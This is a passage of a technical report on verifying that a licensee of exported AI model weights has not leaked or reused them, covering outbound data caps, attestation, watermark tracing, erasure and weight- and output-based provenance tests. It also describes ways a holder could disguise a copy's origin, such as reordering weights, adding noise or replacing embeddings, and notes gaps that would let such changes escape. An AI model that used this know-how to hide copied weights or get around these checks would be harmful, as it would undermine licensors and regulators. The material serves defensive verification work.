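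The total data leaving the building would be useless for this check, because the Operator also sends out large amounts for its other customers. The machines that hold the licensed weights need a separate boundary where equipment counts everything that leaves. Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to enforce the limit on outgoing data there, so that it holds even if nobody notices an attempt to send the weights out. Inspectors can test it by sending a large file of random data across the boundary and checking whether the limit and the alarm work.

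*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that the total is useful evidence because, if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than that, whatever method they used. To apply this to the Operator, the authority has to decide how small a useful copy could be. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites preliminary work suggesting that a copy could be compressed to about one bit per weight if the thief can retrain the model afterwards. For a trillion weights that is 125 gigabytes, an eighth of the licensed file. Under a cap of 10 gigabytes a day, the full file would take 100 days to leave, but the compressed copy would take less than two weeks.

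A cap of 1.25 gigabytes a day would restore the 100 days. The Operator's million daily replies total 3 gigabytes, but text compresses well and weights generally don't. If the Operator compressed its replies to a quarter of their size before sending them across the boundary, it would send 0.75 gigabytes a day and stay under the cap.

At that rate the total would reach 125 gigabytes after 167 days, slightly less than the six months between the Operator's lists. An inspector who came within that time could tell from the total alone that no complete copy had left over the network. After a longer interval, the inspector would also have to check that the traffic consisted of replies. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends letting a message out only if it answers a request that came in. Under that rule, the inspector could take a sample of outgoing messages,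 find the request for each, and rerun some of the requests to see whether the licensed model gives similar answers.

These totals cover only the network. For portable drives, the inspector has to rely on the register of drives, the door records and the two-person rule, which are weaker evidence because people keep them by hand.

### What hardware attestation adds

In attestation, secure hardware signs a measurement of the program it has loaded so that someone elsewhere can check it. The inspector sends the machine a random number, which the processor includes in its signed report. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) sets out three checks on this report. The signature must trace back to the manufacturer, the measurement must match an approved value, and the random number must be the one just sent, so that nobody can reuse an old report.

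An ordinary attestation report from an Nvidia chip would not identify the model, because it contains measurements that identify the chip's firmware and driver (*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, 2025). The approved program therefore has to hash the weights as well. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a system that does this once at startup and includes the hash in its signed statements. The inspector would then know that a particular machine had loaded the licensed weights into the approved software, but would learn nothing from attestation about machines that didn't take part.

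If the exporter encrypted the weights and released the key only to machines that passed, it would also have its own record of every machine able to open the file, which an inspector could compare with the Operator's list. This only works if the approved software never writes the decrypted weights to disk.

All of this depends on the hardware. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) lists what its system takes on trust, including Intel's and Nvidia's protections, Intel's service for verifying reports, and the underlying cryptography. The most serious weakness is to physical attack. According to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), manufacturers kept the protection fast by giving up resistance to physical attacks. The slowdown was under 7 per cent for one small model and almost none for a larger one. That is reasonable when a customer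 rents machines from a cloud company it trusts not to open them. Here, though, the Operator owns the building, so inspectors should seal the servers and check the seals on each visit.

### Reading the mark in a copy found outside

The best public example of a traced leak involved Mistral, a French AI developer. In January 2024 an anonymous user posted a link to a model's files on the message board 4chan, as The Decoder reported, and people who tried it found that it equalled or beat Mistral's best open model in most tests. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that it was an old Mistral model. According to VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model nearing GPT-4 performance*, he blamed "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers" and described the file as compressed and watermarked. The watermark may have led Mistral to the customer,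 or the company may have had other evidence.

That copy attracted attention because somebody published it and it was good. A holder who quietly passed a copy to one other company would attract no such attention. The exporter would have to depend on tips from employees, files obtained by courts or police, and tests for its marks in public services that seemed suspiciously capable.

If the tester has the file, reading the mark can be quite precise. Liu, Shin and Wang (2026), in *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, give each licensee a code with 16 positions and four possible symbols at each. Every symbol at every position has its own small set of changes to the weights, 64 sets in all, and the exporter adds the 16 that spell out the licensee's code. To read it, the tester subtracts the exporter's unmarked original from the suspect file, leaving a difference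 D, and finds the amounts b that best fit

D ≈ b₁U₁ + b₂U₂ + … + b₆₄U₆₄

where each U is one of the 64 sets. In undamaged copies, the amounts came out above 0.9998 for the sets that were present and about 0.0001 for the rest.

If the suspect model is available only through a service, the tester sends prompts containing secret triggers and works out which code best explains the replies. Using 128 queries and only the text of the replies, Liu and colleagues recovered 234 of 240 complete codes, with no false alarms on unmarked models. Compressing the models to 4 bits made this harder, but they could still read at least 84 per cent of the code positions from replies and every position from the weights.

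The method also worked when several licensees averaged their copies. With 100 licensees, the researchers always identified at least one member of groups of up to 30, and they made no accusation when the evidence was ambiguous. With 10,000 licensees, this worked only for groups of up to five. The researchers were testing their own scheme, on models of 7 to 30 billion weights.

Marks made of prompts and unusual replies are easier to read because the tester just counts matches. If fine-tuning leaves 70 per cent of them working, a copy that came from the Operator should match about 70 of the Operator's 100 marks. Another holder's copy should match about 18, because it shares a quarter of the marks by chance and fine-tuning disables some of those too. The suggested threshold of 60 separates the two, but the tester should still score every holder before naming one.

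### Who lost the copy

A match connects the leaked file to the Operator's copy, but the exporter made that copy and may have kept one, so the leak could have come from either. The most useful evidence against the Operator would be changes made only on its machines. If the file includes fine-tuning that the Operator did for a customer in May, it left the Operator's control in May or later. The inspector can check for such changes by comparing the file with the versions the Operator has had to keep.

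If the leaked file is exactly as the exporter sent it, the mark can't show whether the exporter or the Operator leaked it. The exporter should have to show its own records of who assembled the marked copy, where it was stored, and when it was deleted. It would be safer for the exporter to keep only the unmarked original and the sealed code, and to rebuild the Operator's copy if needed. The exporter should also put separate marks in the copies its own staff use, so that an inside leak would match its own code.

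The authority should also set the acceptable risk of a false accusation in advance. *ZK-Trace* (2026), which traces small models used to detect interference with satellite navigation, limits the combined risk of wrongly accusing someone or wrongly reporting tampering to one in 1,000 per investigation. Its simpler tests identified the right source in all 400 trials with 40 parties. However, its marks reduce accuracy by around five or six percentage points, which would be too much for a commercial model.

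A missing mark doesn't clear the Operator. The file may be unrelated to the licensed model, or someone may have altered it heavily or deliberately removed the mark. Ordinary fine-tuning is an unlikely explanation, because a copy that kept 70 per cent of its marks would practically never fail all 100. If the weights closely match the exporter's original and carry no mark, the exporter should investigate its own staff first. If they match only loosely, the tester needs a lineage test.

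### When the licence ends

Inspectors should hash and test everything before the Operator deletes anything, because deletion destroys the evidence of what the Operator did with the model. They can then watch staff erase the licensed copy, its backups and its fine-tuned versions, and record the serial number of each drive. If the Operator encrypted a drive from the start, destroying every copy of the key is enough and takes seconds.

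*Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025) is the current US government guidance on erasing drives. The summary of the previous edition, *NIST Special Publication 800-88, Revision 1* (Regenscheid, Feldman and Witte, 2015), defines erasure as making the data on the media infeasible to reach "for a given level of effort", so it applies only to the particular drive being erased. An Operator could follow the guidance perfectly on every drive the inspector saw and still have a copy of the weights on another drive.

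A better procedure would not close this gap for an ordinary file. *Proving Erasure* (2019) explains that copying ordinary information is undetectable, so a holder can't prove that it kept no backup. A limited proof is possible for a device whose memory has a known size. The inspector fills the device with random data and asks for an answer that the device can give only if it has stored all of that data, which leaves no room for the weights. *Quantum Proofs of Deletion for Learning with Errors* (2022) describes stronger methods for data encoded in quantum states, which nobody can copy exactly, but these methods would not help with a file on the Operator's disks.

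The authority should therefore ask a director of the Operator to sign a statement that lists every copy the company made, everyone who had access, and any loss it suspects. The statement could be false, but if a file containing one of the Operator's fine-tuned versions turned up two years later, investigators could compare it with the statement and ask about a particular copy and particular people. This requires the exporter to keep the unmarked original and the sealed marks after the licence ends, and the authority to keep the hashes of the versions the Operator deleted.

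## Testing the holder's other models from their weights

A tester can use the licence's right to examine files to look for the licensed copy's weights in the Operator's 40 other models. This works for fine-tuned, merged and compressed models but reveals little about distilled ones.

### Comparing the numbers directly

The simplest measure is cosine similarity. A program takes a matrix A from the licensed copy and the corresponding matrix B from another model, multiplies each pair of matching weights, adds up the products and divides by the overall size of the two matrices:

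cos(A, B) = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (√Σaᵢ² × √Σbᵢ²)

Identical matrices score 1. If two matrices with a million entries each are independent, the positive and negative products of their entries nearly cancel, so the score is close to 0, with a standard deviation of about 1/√1,000,000, or 0.001.

Fine-tuning barely lowers the score. If the changes are 5 per cent as large as the original weights and point in an unrelated direction, the score is 1/√(1 + 0.05²), or 0.9988. Real models score similarly. *REEF* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports 0.9985 between Llama-2-7B and Vicuna, a chat model that other developers fine-tuned from it on 370 million tokens.

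Unrelated models deviate from the theory. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 0.034 across 588 unrelated pairs, 34 times the theoretical standard deviation. Some weights probably have a similar average in every model. The tester should therefore set the threshold from real unrelated models.

Merging the licensed weights with an unrelated model's lowers the score. If the Operator averages the two and gives the licensed weights a share s, the expected score is s/√(s² + (1 − s)²). That is 0.71 for a half, 0.24 for a fifth and 0.11 for a tenth, which is close to what unrelated models can reach. But averaging two unrelated models usually produces one that doesn't work, so a real merge would more likely combine the licensed copy with one of its relatives. The score would then stay high, but it would be hard to tell which relative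 the merged model came from. Zhang and colleagues' test of merged weights has this problem. The merged model scored above 0.998 against each of its three parents, but all three were fine-tuned versions of Mistral-7B, so a relative that had contributed nothing would also have scored well.

The score also depends on how the program lines up the weights. In the REEF experiments, it fell from 0.9985 for Vicuna to 0.025 for WizardMath, which had about five times as much fine-tuning. That drop is far too steep to be the effect of training, and another measure of the same pair stayed at 0.9994. The program joined all of a model's weights into one long list, and a single extra row in the vocabulary table probably put every later number out of line. A tester should convert compressed weights back to ordinary numbers, then compare one matrix at a time.

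### Cancelling out a change of order

A holder can also deliberately rearrange a model's weights so that they no longer line up with the original's. Part of each layer calculates W₂ f(W₁x), where x is the input, f is a simple function applied to each number separately, and the matrices W₁ and W₂ hold the weights of several thousand units. If the holder reorders the rows of W₁ and the columns of W₂ in the same way, the model gives exactly the same answers. This takes no training, but when Zhang and colleagues did it to Llama-2-7B, the cosine similarity with the original fell to zero.

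HuRef, a 2023 method, multiplies matrices together so that any reordering cancels out. Suppose the reordering P turns a model's embeddings E (a table with one row of numbers for each token) into EP, and the next matrix Q into PᵀQ. Their product is EPPᵀQ, which equals EQ because multiplying by PPᵀ changes nothing. HuRef builds larger products of this kind, whose rows and columns stand for tokens. According to the survey *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025), the original method then turned the result into a picture that people could compare by eye. Later researchers mostly skip the picture and calculate the cosine similarity of the products.

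Tang and colleagues tested this version on 56 models from seven families, with 1.7 to 14 billion weights each, including fine-tuned, merged and compressed versions and models with adapters. With a threshold of 0.5, HuRef caught 94 per cent of the 98 related pairs and flagged none of the 672 unrelated ones. It works less well after long further training. In the REEF experiments, its score was 0.9949 for Vicuna but 0.50 after 13 billion tokens of further training and 0.23 after 700 billion, about a third as much text as Llama-2 was first trained on. Even 0.23 is well above Tang and colleagues' average of 0.003 for unrelated pairs, so a lower threshold would probably catch such models.

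Another group of methods uses singular values, which measure how strongly a matrix stretches its inputs in different directions. Reordering or rotating a matrix doesn't change them, and multiplying the whole matrix by a constant changes them all in proportion. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models*, therefore use the ratios between them. In *SELF* (2025), a fingerprint based on singular values and eigenvalues changed by only 0.0049 after the experimenters reordered a whole model. These methods need only the weight files, but there is less evidence on how well they work for merged models. *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that separated 29 pairs of models perfectly, as HuRef did, but leaves merged models, larger models and chance matches in large collections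 for further study.

### Finding the rotation between two models

*Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* (Zhang and Goldstein, 2025) describes the most convincing method of 2025, called MDIR. MDIR takes the rows of each model's embedding table for tokens that both models use, and calculates the rotation that brings one table as close as possible to the other. This rotation should be random if the models started from different random numbers, but close to no rotation, or to a simple reordering of the columns, if one came from the other. Training has almost no tendency to rotate a model's internal numbers, however long it continues, because rotating them all together doesn't affect the model's answers.

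A standard matching procedure then finds the reordering that best fits the rotation and gives the fit a score c. If the tables have n columns, identical models score n. The probability that two unrelated models would reach a score of c is at most about

n! × exp(−c²/2)

where n! is the number of possible reorderings. To test the method, Zhang and Goldstein threw away the embeddings of a small Qwen model with 896 columns, gave it a different vocabulary and trained it again. After 3.3 billion tokens, c was 180, only a fifth of the maximum, but the chance of an accidental match was already about 10⁻⁴⁷⁵⁰. After 1.6 billion tokens, c was 95 and the test found nothing. Someone who replaced the embeddings and trained the model only briefly might therefore escape, because the published procedure examines other matrices only after the embeddings match. An inspector should examine several matrices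 whatever the embeddings show.

On LeafBench, the benchmark of 149 model versions, MDIR classified every pair correctly. Zhang and Goldstein then tested 25 more models, covering cases that LeafBench lacks. MDIR matched Llama-3.2-1B to Llama-3.1-8B, which Meta had pruned to make the smaller model. It also matched a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token uses only some of the weights, to the smaller ordinary model that Alibaba had built it from. It found no link between DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, which different companies developed independently. Kimi K2 has about a trillion weights, which is close to the Operator's scale, but this is only one case.

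MDIR would also spare the authority most of the work of collecting hundreds of unrelated models to set a threshold, because the formula gives the probability of a false match directly. On LeafBench, any threshold from 0.001 down to 10⁻¹²⁵¹⁰⁵ gave the same results. The formula assumes that unrelated models have random rotations, which has held so far but is worth checking on models of the Operator's size. The method also can't identify which of two related models came first, and Zhang and Goldstein acknowledge that some combinations of changes might hide a match.

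### Comparing what happens inside the models

A tester can also run both models on the same questions and compare their internal activity. In REEF, Zhang and colleagues gave each model 200 questions and recorded its 18th layer's output at the end of each one. For each model, they made a 200 by 200 table of how similar its outputs were for each pair of questions. Reordering a model's units does not change this table. They compared the two models' tables using CKA, the similarity measure that gave misleading scores in the *FNF* experiments. Models derived from Llama-2-7B scored 0.997 on average and unrelated models 0.22. Even the model with 700 billion tokens of further training scored 0.996.

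Tang and colleagues used the same questions and the same layer but got an average score of 0.73 for unrelated pairs. With the threshold at 0.5, REEF flagged all 672 of them. Part of the problem was that 200 questions are too few for models with thousands of internal dimensions. Two sets of random numbers with 8,192 dimensions each scored 0.976. A corrected formula brought this down to 0.001, but seven independently trained models still scored between 0.61 and 0.80 against each other. The same seven designs with random weights mostly scored lower, averaging 0.46, so training seems to make models more alike. It is unclear why the two teams' scores for unrelated models differ so much. An authority should not accuse anyone based on a high REEF score.

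Tang and colleagues instead propose TrFP, which measures how much each layer changes the numbers it receives. If h is the list of numbers entering a layer and h′ the list leaving it, the program records |h′ − h|/|h|, the difference between this ratio and the previous layer's, and how far the numbers have moved since the first layer. It does this for 200 short texts, subtracts the average for each layer, and compares the resulting patterns. Changing the order of the units doesn't affect these quantities, because they are all lengths or ratios of lengths. With the same threshold, TrFP identified all 98 related pairs and flagged none of the unrelated ones.

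| Method | What the tester compares | Related pairs caught by Tang and colleagues | Unrelated pairs they flagged | Relatives caught on LeafBench with 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | Weights, one by one | 92% of 84 | 0 of 588 | Not tested |
| HuRef | Products of weight matrices | 94% of 98 | 0 of 672 | 94% |
| REEF | Internal responses at one layer | 100% of 98 | 672 of 672 | 63% |
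| TrFP | How each layer changes its input | 100% of 98 | 0 of 672 | Not tested |
| MDIR | Rotation between embedding tables | Not tested | Not tested | 100% |

The people who designed TrFP and MDIR reported the perfect scores for those methods. The 672 unrelated pairs are also weaker evidence than 672 independent pairs would be, because they involve only seven families, and any resemblance between two families would have produced many false alarms at once. MDIR would still be the best first test, because it needs no test questions and gives a probability. TrFP would be a good second test, since it uses different evidence and is unlikely to fail for the same reasons.

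The 2025 and 2024 teams also both tried to hide a model's origin. Zhang and Goldstein added random noise to the embeddings of Llama-3.2-3B. When the noise was as large as the weights, the model's score on a standard knowledge test fell from 54 to 26 per cent, about what guessing would achieve, but MDIR still measured more than 99 per cent of the maximum match. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a model to lower its REEF score, which made the model unusable. These results are reassuring, though a company with plenty of time might find a method that does less damage.

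### The Pangu dispute

In July 2025, a group calling itself the Honest AGI Community accused Huawei of building its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Both companies had published their weights, so anyone could compare them. In *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025) examined the four matrices in each layer that control attention, the process by which a model relates each token to earlier ones. They calculated the standard deviation of each matrix's weights, which measures how widely the weights are spread. This produced four sequences for each model, with one number per layer, and they calculated how closely the two models' sequences rose and fell together.

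The correlations between Pangu and Qwen were 0.87, 0.93, 0.94 and 0.97, averaging 0.927. Most other pairs among the 12 models compared scored between 0.3 and 0.7, and models within the Qwen family scored between 0.4 and 0.9. The measure also showed close matches for several models whose ancestry was public. Yoon and colleagues concluded that Huawei had converted Qwen into a mixture-of-experts model and trained it further, a process called upcycling. They also alleged that Huawei's technical report was partly fabricated and that core members of Huawei's team probably knew.

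Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab, which developed Pangu, denied the accusation within days. It said it had developed and trained the model itself and had not built it by further training another company's model.

The resemblance is striking, but the measurement can't support everything the accusers inferred from it. A standard deviation can't show what Huawei's staff knew. The paper also treats the resemblance that remained after Pangu's reported training on 13 trillion tokens as proof that the measure is robust, which assumes that the accusation is true. A few dozen numbers that change gradually from layer to layer can also correlate well by chance, because neighbouring layers don't provide independent evidence.

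Later tests of the measure had mixed results. In Zhang and Goldstein's comparison on LeafBench, it caught 99 per cent of related models with 1 per cent false alarms, better than HuRef. However, Chen, Shang and Liu (2026), in *Who Built This Model?*, tested it on a wider range of pairs and found that scores for independently trained models overlapped with scores for models of different sizes from the same series. Fine-tuned models scored at least 0.999 against their base models, much higher than Pangu scored against Qwen. That gap doesn't clear Huawei either, because an upcycled model with very long further training might well score below 0.999. Zhang and Goldstein still listed Pangu as a model of unclear origin.

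An inspector at the Operator would have better evidence than the accusers did, because the licence requires the Operator to keep the starting file of every training run. If Huawei had started from scratch, a starting file from its training run would contain only random numbers. The dispute is a good reason to treat one high score as grounds for requesting that file, not yet as a finding.

### Innocent resemblance

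Two companies that use the same published design can build models whose matrices have the same shapes without either copying the other. Zhang and colleagues used REEF to compare Llama-2-7B with two models of the same design that other groups had trained from scratch on different data, and found low similarity scores. Matching layer sizes are therefore a reason to test a model, but they aren't evidence of copying.

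Tang and colleagues found that shared training data causes problems for tests of internal activity, but it seems to matter much less for MDIR. Zhang and Goldstein trained four small models from two sets of random starting numbers and two collections of text. MDIR linked the models that shared starting numbers, even when they had learned from different text. It found no significant link between models with different starting numbers, even when they had learned from the same text. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) describes another statistical test of whether two models began from independent random numbers. This test gives valid probabilities whatever the training data, and it correctly identified every related pair among 21 openly released models. One innocent but unlikely explanation for a match is that two developers used the same public training program, layer sizes and default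 random seed, and so could have started from identical numbers.

The most likely innocent cause of a match is a common ancestor. Suppose the exporter published an open model C and later trained it further to make the licensed model L. If the Operator had legitimately fine-tuned C to make one of its own models, S, almost every test would find that S and L were related. MDIR can't resolve this, because it doesn't measure which of two relatives is closer.

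The tester could subtract the ancestor's weights, C, from both models and compare the remaining changes using cos(S − C, L − C). If the Operator started from C, its changes should have little in common with the exporter's, and the score should be low. If it started from L, S also contains the exporter's changes, and the score would be about 1/√(1 + 2²), or 0.45, even if the Operator's further changes were twice as large as the exporter's. The comparison would also help with merges of relatives. It remains a proposal, and two companies that fine-tune the same model for similar purposes might make partly similar changes. The exporter should therefore try the comparison on several versions of C before setting a threshold, and would have to give the tester C if it hadn't published it.

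The comparison set should therefore also include the popular open models that the Operator might have started from. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to test a suspect model against such a pool. The program measures the distance between the suspect and every model in the pool, checks whether the closest is closer than chance would explain, removes it if so, and repeats until no remaining model stands out.

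The procedure was tested on 455 models with up to 3 billion weights. The tests compared the models' outputs, but the procedure also accepts other similarity scores. When a pool of 50 contained two true ancestors, it found both 96 per cent of the time and listed 2.1 models on average. Its main guarantee limits the chance of missing a true ancestor. The procedure can list a model that isn't an ancestor but resembles the suspect more than the others do, so the Operator would still need the chance to explain a match.

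### The order of work for the 40 models

The tester should start with the comparisons that take little compute and run them on all 40 models. The times below assume each model is as large as the licensed one, about a terabyte, and the disks can be read at 2 gigabytes a second.

1. Check each file's hash against the Operator's list (about six hours), then record the number and size of the layers and the vocabulary.
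2. Run MDIR on the embeddings. A table with 100,000 tokens and 8,000 columns takes up about 0.8 gigabytes, so reading all 41 tables takes less than 20 seconds and the calculations should take minutes. Zhang and Goldstein designed the method to compare one pair of matrices at a time, so it doesn't need a large machine.
3. Compare the remaining weights layer by layer with cosine similarity and HuRef. If the program reads the licensed copy again for each comparison, it has to read 80 terabytes, which takes about 11 hours. It needs only one layer of each model in memory at a time, perhaps 17 gigabytes from each.
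4. Run TrFP on every model that is large enough to matter. This needs an eight-chip server that can hold the whole model. Loading takes about eight minutes for each, or under six hours altogether, and answering 200 short prompts adds little.
5. For any model that stands out, repeat the tests with the comparison models, subtract any common ancestor, and ask for the starting file and training logs.

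This adds up to about a day of machine time, but the visit would take longer because models from different developers store their weights in different layouts, and somebody has to match the layers before the program can compare them. The tester should practise on open models of the same types beforehand. A model whose embeddings show no match should still go through the later steps, because the Operator could have replaced the embeddings.

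If a model does stand out, the tester can often learn more than its ancestry. MDIR can match individual layers. It showed that SOLAR-10.7B consists of the first 24 layers of Mistral-7B followed by the last 24. Matching layers this way would help an inspector recognise a model that the Operator had assembled from parts of the licensed one.

Chen and colleagues also found a score that falls as fine-tuning increases, based on how far the main directions in each weight matrix have turned. For Llama-3.1-8B, the score was 0.98 after fine-tuning on a tenth of a standard dataset and 0.89 after using all of it. The inspector could use such a score to check whether the amount of training recorded in the Operator's logs is plausible. However, no single scale applies to all models. Alibaba's own fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.82 and its version of Qwen3-4B scored 0.21. The exporter would therefore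 have to supply scores from versions of the licensed model that it had trained by known amounts. Even then, the score could at most cast doubt on the logs, not replace them as the measure of the licence's 25 per cent limit.

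## Testing models from their outputs alone

An inspector can compare weights only if somebody hands over the files. The Operator or its government could refuse, and a suspect model may be running at another company that never signed the licence. The tester can then only send the model text and read the replies, as a customer would. These tests check whether a model inherited weights from the licensed copy, and researchers have improved them quickly since early 2025. The largest model in any of the studies below has about 20 billion weights, a fiftieth of the licensed model's size.

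The exporter can run the licensed model on the test questions in its own country and give the tester the answers, so nobody has to move a controlled file. If the suspect model's answers match, the authority has grounds to demand its weights, and comparing those with the licensed model's weights would confirm or dismiss the suspicion.

### The agreement test

Suppose an informant claims that a company in another country is selling access to a model built from the Operator's copy. The tester sends 1,000 unfinished sentences to the company's service and records the next token it gives for each. The suspect model gives the same token as the licensed model (the reference) on 130 of them. The tester also runs the sentences through several comparison models that could not have been built from the licensed one. The suspect agrees with the closest of these on 80.

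The null hypothesis is that the suspect agrees with the licensed model no more often than with an unrelated one, which here means a true rate of at most 8 per cent. The alternative is that it agrees more often. If the true rate were 8 per cent, the tester would expect 80 matches, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.08 × 0.92), or 8.6. The suspect had 50 more than that:

z = (130 − 80) / 8.6 ≈ 5.8

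If the 8 per cent were known exactly, a score this high would occur by chance about three times in a billion. But the tester measured the 8 per cent on the same 1,000 sentences, so it also has some error. Allowing for error in both counts lowers the z-score to about 3.6, which would occur by chance roughly one time in 7,500. The result is still strong. A tester who checked all 40 of the Operator's models this way, and wanted at most a 5 per cent chance of any false alarm, would need odds longer than one in 800, and this result meets that threshold.

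The z-score shows that the difference did not come from an unlucky choice of sentences, but it can't show why the suspect resembles the licensed model. Finding the reason requires well-chosen comparison models. If the suspect and the licensed model both specialise in medicine and the comparison models are general chatbots, the suspect will agree with the licensed model more often than they do, whatever its origin. If a comparison model secretly descends from the licensed one, the baseline will be too high and a real derivative may go undetected. Easy sentences also spoil the test, because every model completes them the same way.

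*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports a misleading result from Pythia, a family of open research models. Pythia's developers trained one 1.4-billion-weight model on a large text collection and, separately, another on the same collection with the duplicates removed. Neither descends from the other, but they gave the same next token on 80 per cent of prompts. A fine-tuned version of the first model agreed with its parent on only 77 per cent, and ten models from other developers agreed with the first model on 49 to 65 per cent. The agreement test would therefore have wrongly identified the two Pythia models as related, with odds of coincidence of about one in 100,000. Such similar training data is an extreme case, but leading developers train on much of the same public text, and two models from one developer may share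 far more.

### What the test achieves on real models

Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, developed the agreement test and tried it on more than 600 models from the public library Hugging Face, each with at most about 4 billion weights. Their prompts are unfinished sentences of five to twenty words, such as "The surgeon prepared the instruments for a delicate". They call a model derived only if it agrees with the suspected parent significantly more often than with every comparison model.

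With 3,000 prompts per model, the test found 80 to 90 per cent of the derived models when it had to pick the parent from a set of candidates, and 90 to 95 per cent of the matches it reported were correct. Checking a single suspected parent, as a licence inspector would, is easier. In that case nearly all the reported matches were correct, and the test found about the same share of derived models.

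On the more varied of the two sets of models, going from 500 to 2,000 prompts raised the share of derived models found from 56 to 77 per cent. But the share of accusations that were correct fell from 95 to 92 per cent, because the test started to detect faint resemblances between models that weren't related by descent. More prompts also can't help when the true parent isn't the closest match, which happened in 7 per cent of cases on one set and 11 per cent on the other.

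Using too few comparison models reduced accuracy much more. With four chosen at random from ten general-purpose models, only 55 per cent of accusations were correct. With four from the more varied set, under 10 per cent were correct. The authority should therefore choose the comparison models carefully and, if the suspect model specialises in code, include other coding models.

Nikolić and colleagues found that selecting prompts on which the candidate models disagree most cut the number needed from 3,000 to 500 with no loss of accuracy. The two most similar models trained from scratch agreed on 64 per cent of ordinary prompts but only 16 per cent of the selected ones. The low rates in the invented example, 13 and 8 per cent, would be realistic only with selected prompts.

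### Searching for sharper questions

Hu and colleagues' test uses prompts tailored to the reference model instead of ordinary sentences. It starts with 300 pairs of common words, such as two animals or two colours. For each pair, a program searches for a 20-token string to add to the instruction "Randomly output a word from your vocabulary". The string should make the model slightly more likely to output one word of the pair than the other, and unlikely to output any other word. The difference has to be slight so that an unrelated model is unlikely to share it. The prompts work a little like copy marks, but nobody has to plant anything in the model.

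The tester sends the prompts to the suspect and counts how many of the 300 preferences it shares. Hu and colleagues measured how often 13 unrelated models shared them by chance, and flagged any suspect that scored more than 1.64 standard deviations above those models' average. If the service reveals token probabilities, each prompt needs one query. Otherwise the tester sends each prompt 100 times and counts the replies. These 30,000 queries took about 28 minutes on a single graphics card. Repeating the prompts more often did not prevent false alarms, which rose to 9.3 per cent for one base model at 200 repeats.

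Using text alone, the test identified between 87 and 96 per cent of fine-tuned versions of the five base models and wrongly flagged at most 1.5 per cent of unrelated models. For two larger models, of 14 and 20 billion weights, it identified about 90 per cent of fine-tuned versions and raised no false alarms. The false-alarm rates are less certain than the hundreds of unrelated models tested would suggest, because those models were all versions of a few base models.

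Both tests also depend on the exact text that reaches the model. A chat service usually wraps the customer's message in formatting and standing instructions that the customer never sees. A raw model may complete an unfinished sentence, while its chat version may offer to help with it.

Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026), in *Stemma*, avoid much of this problem by asking multiple-choice questions and recording only which option the model picks. They start with 3,000 questions from MMLU, a standard test of general knowledge, and put each one to the reference model with the options in four different orders. They keep a question if the reference model gets it wrong, usually picks the same wrong option, and on average prefers that option to the others, and if an unrelated model usually picks something else. Correct answers wouldn't help identify the model, because every good model gives them. They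 use the best 40 questions as the fingerprint.

The tester asks the suspect model those 40 questions in the same four orders and counts how many of the 160 replies repeat the reference model's mistakes. In one illustration with Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B as the reference, its official chat version gave the same answer to 39 of the 40 questions. A smaller Alibaba model with a separate origin matched 10 of the reference's answers, the number expected from guessing among four options.

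Zhang and colleagues tried Stemma on 56 models from five model families and seven separate lineages, each with 1.7 to 14 billion weights. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of unrelated pairs, Stemma caught 88 per cent of related pairs, compared with 19 per cent for Nikolić's agreement test and 7 per cent for Hu's word preferences. The comparison is a little unfair to Hu's test, because the full version would have taken too long to run and the team used a third of the prompts and a fifth of the search effort. The agreement test did poorly mostly because of the difference in formatting. When the team sent every model plain text, the agreement test caught 82 per cent of related pairs against Stemma's 90, and ranked the pairs slightly better overall. A tester who controls the format can still use the agreement test, but one who is only a customer of a chat service should prefer Stemma.

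### Suspects with several possible parents

A common ancestor can mislead these tests, as it can a comparison of weights. The provenance sets of Qiu and colleagues, which are built by testing a suspect model against a whole pool of candidates, are useful here too. To judge whether the closest candidate stands out, the program shuffles each prompt's distances among the candidates 1,000 times and counts how often a shuffled table produces a candidate as close as the real one. If that happens in 5 per cent of the shuffles or fewer, the candidate goes on the list of possible ancestors.

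The default is 100,000 prompts per model, although results levelled off somewhere between 15,000 and 70,000. Qiu and colleagues identified the right parent, or correctly found none in the pool, for more than 95 per cent of the 100 fine-tuned models in one of Nikolić's sets. But in larger pools, the test sometimes listed relatives of the true parent alongside it or in its place. For the Operator, the list might well contain both the licensed model and an open model by the same exporter. An inspector would then know which models to compare by weights, but not whether there had been a breach.

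An empty list is useful to an honest holder. When the pool contained no ancestor, the program calculated an average probability above 0.85 that chance alone would produce the closest candidate's distance. When the pool did contain an ancestor, that probability was close to zero. A high probability means only that the test found no link, and the guarantee behind it holds strictly only as the number of prompts grows very large.

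### Using the exporter's training record

Kuditipudi and colleagues almost entirely avoid the problem of shared training data, but their test requires the order of the exporter's training data, which only the exporter has. Language models remember text from late in training slightly better than text from early in training. Developers normally shuffle their training data, so the order is random. Another company might train on exactly the same text, but its model could reflect the exporter's order only by chance.

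The test has four steps.

1. The exporter draws a random sample of short passages from its training record, noting when in training the model saw each one.
2. The tester measures how probable the suspect model finds each passage.
3. The tester subtracts the same measurement for an independent model, because some passages are easier to predict than others.
4. The tester calculates the rank correlation between these scores and the order of training.

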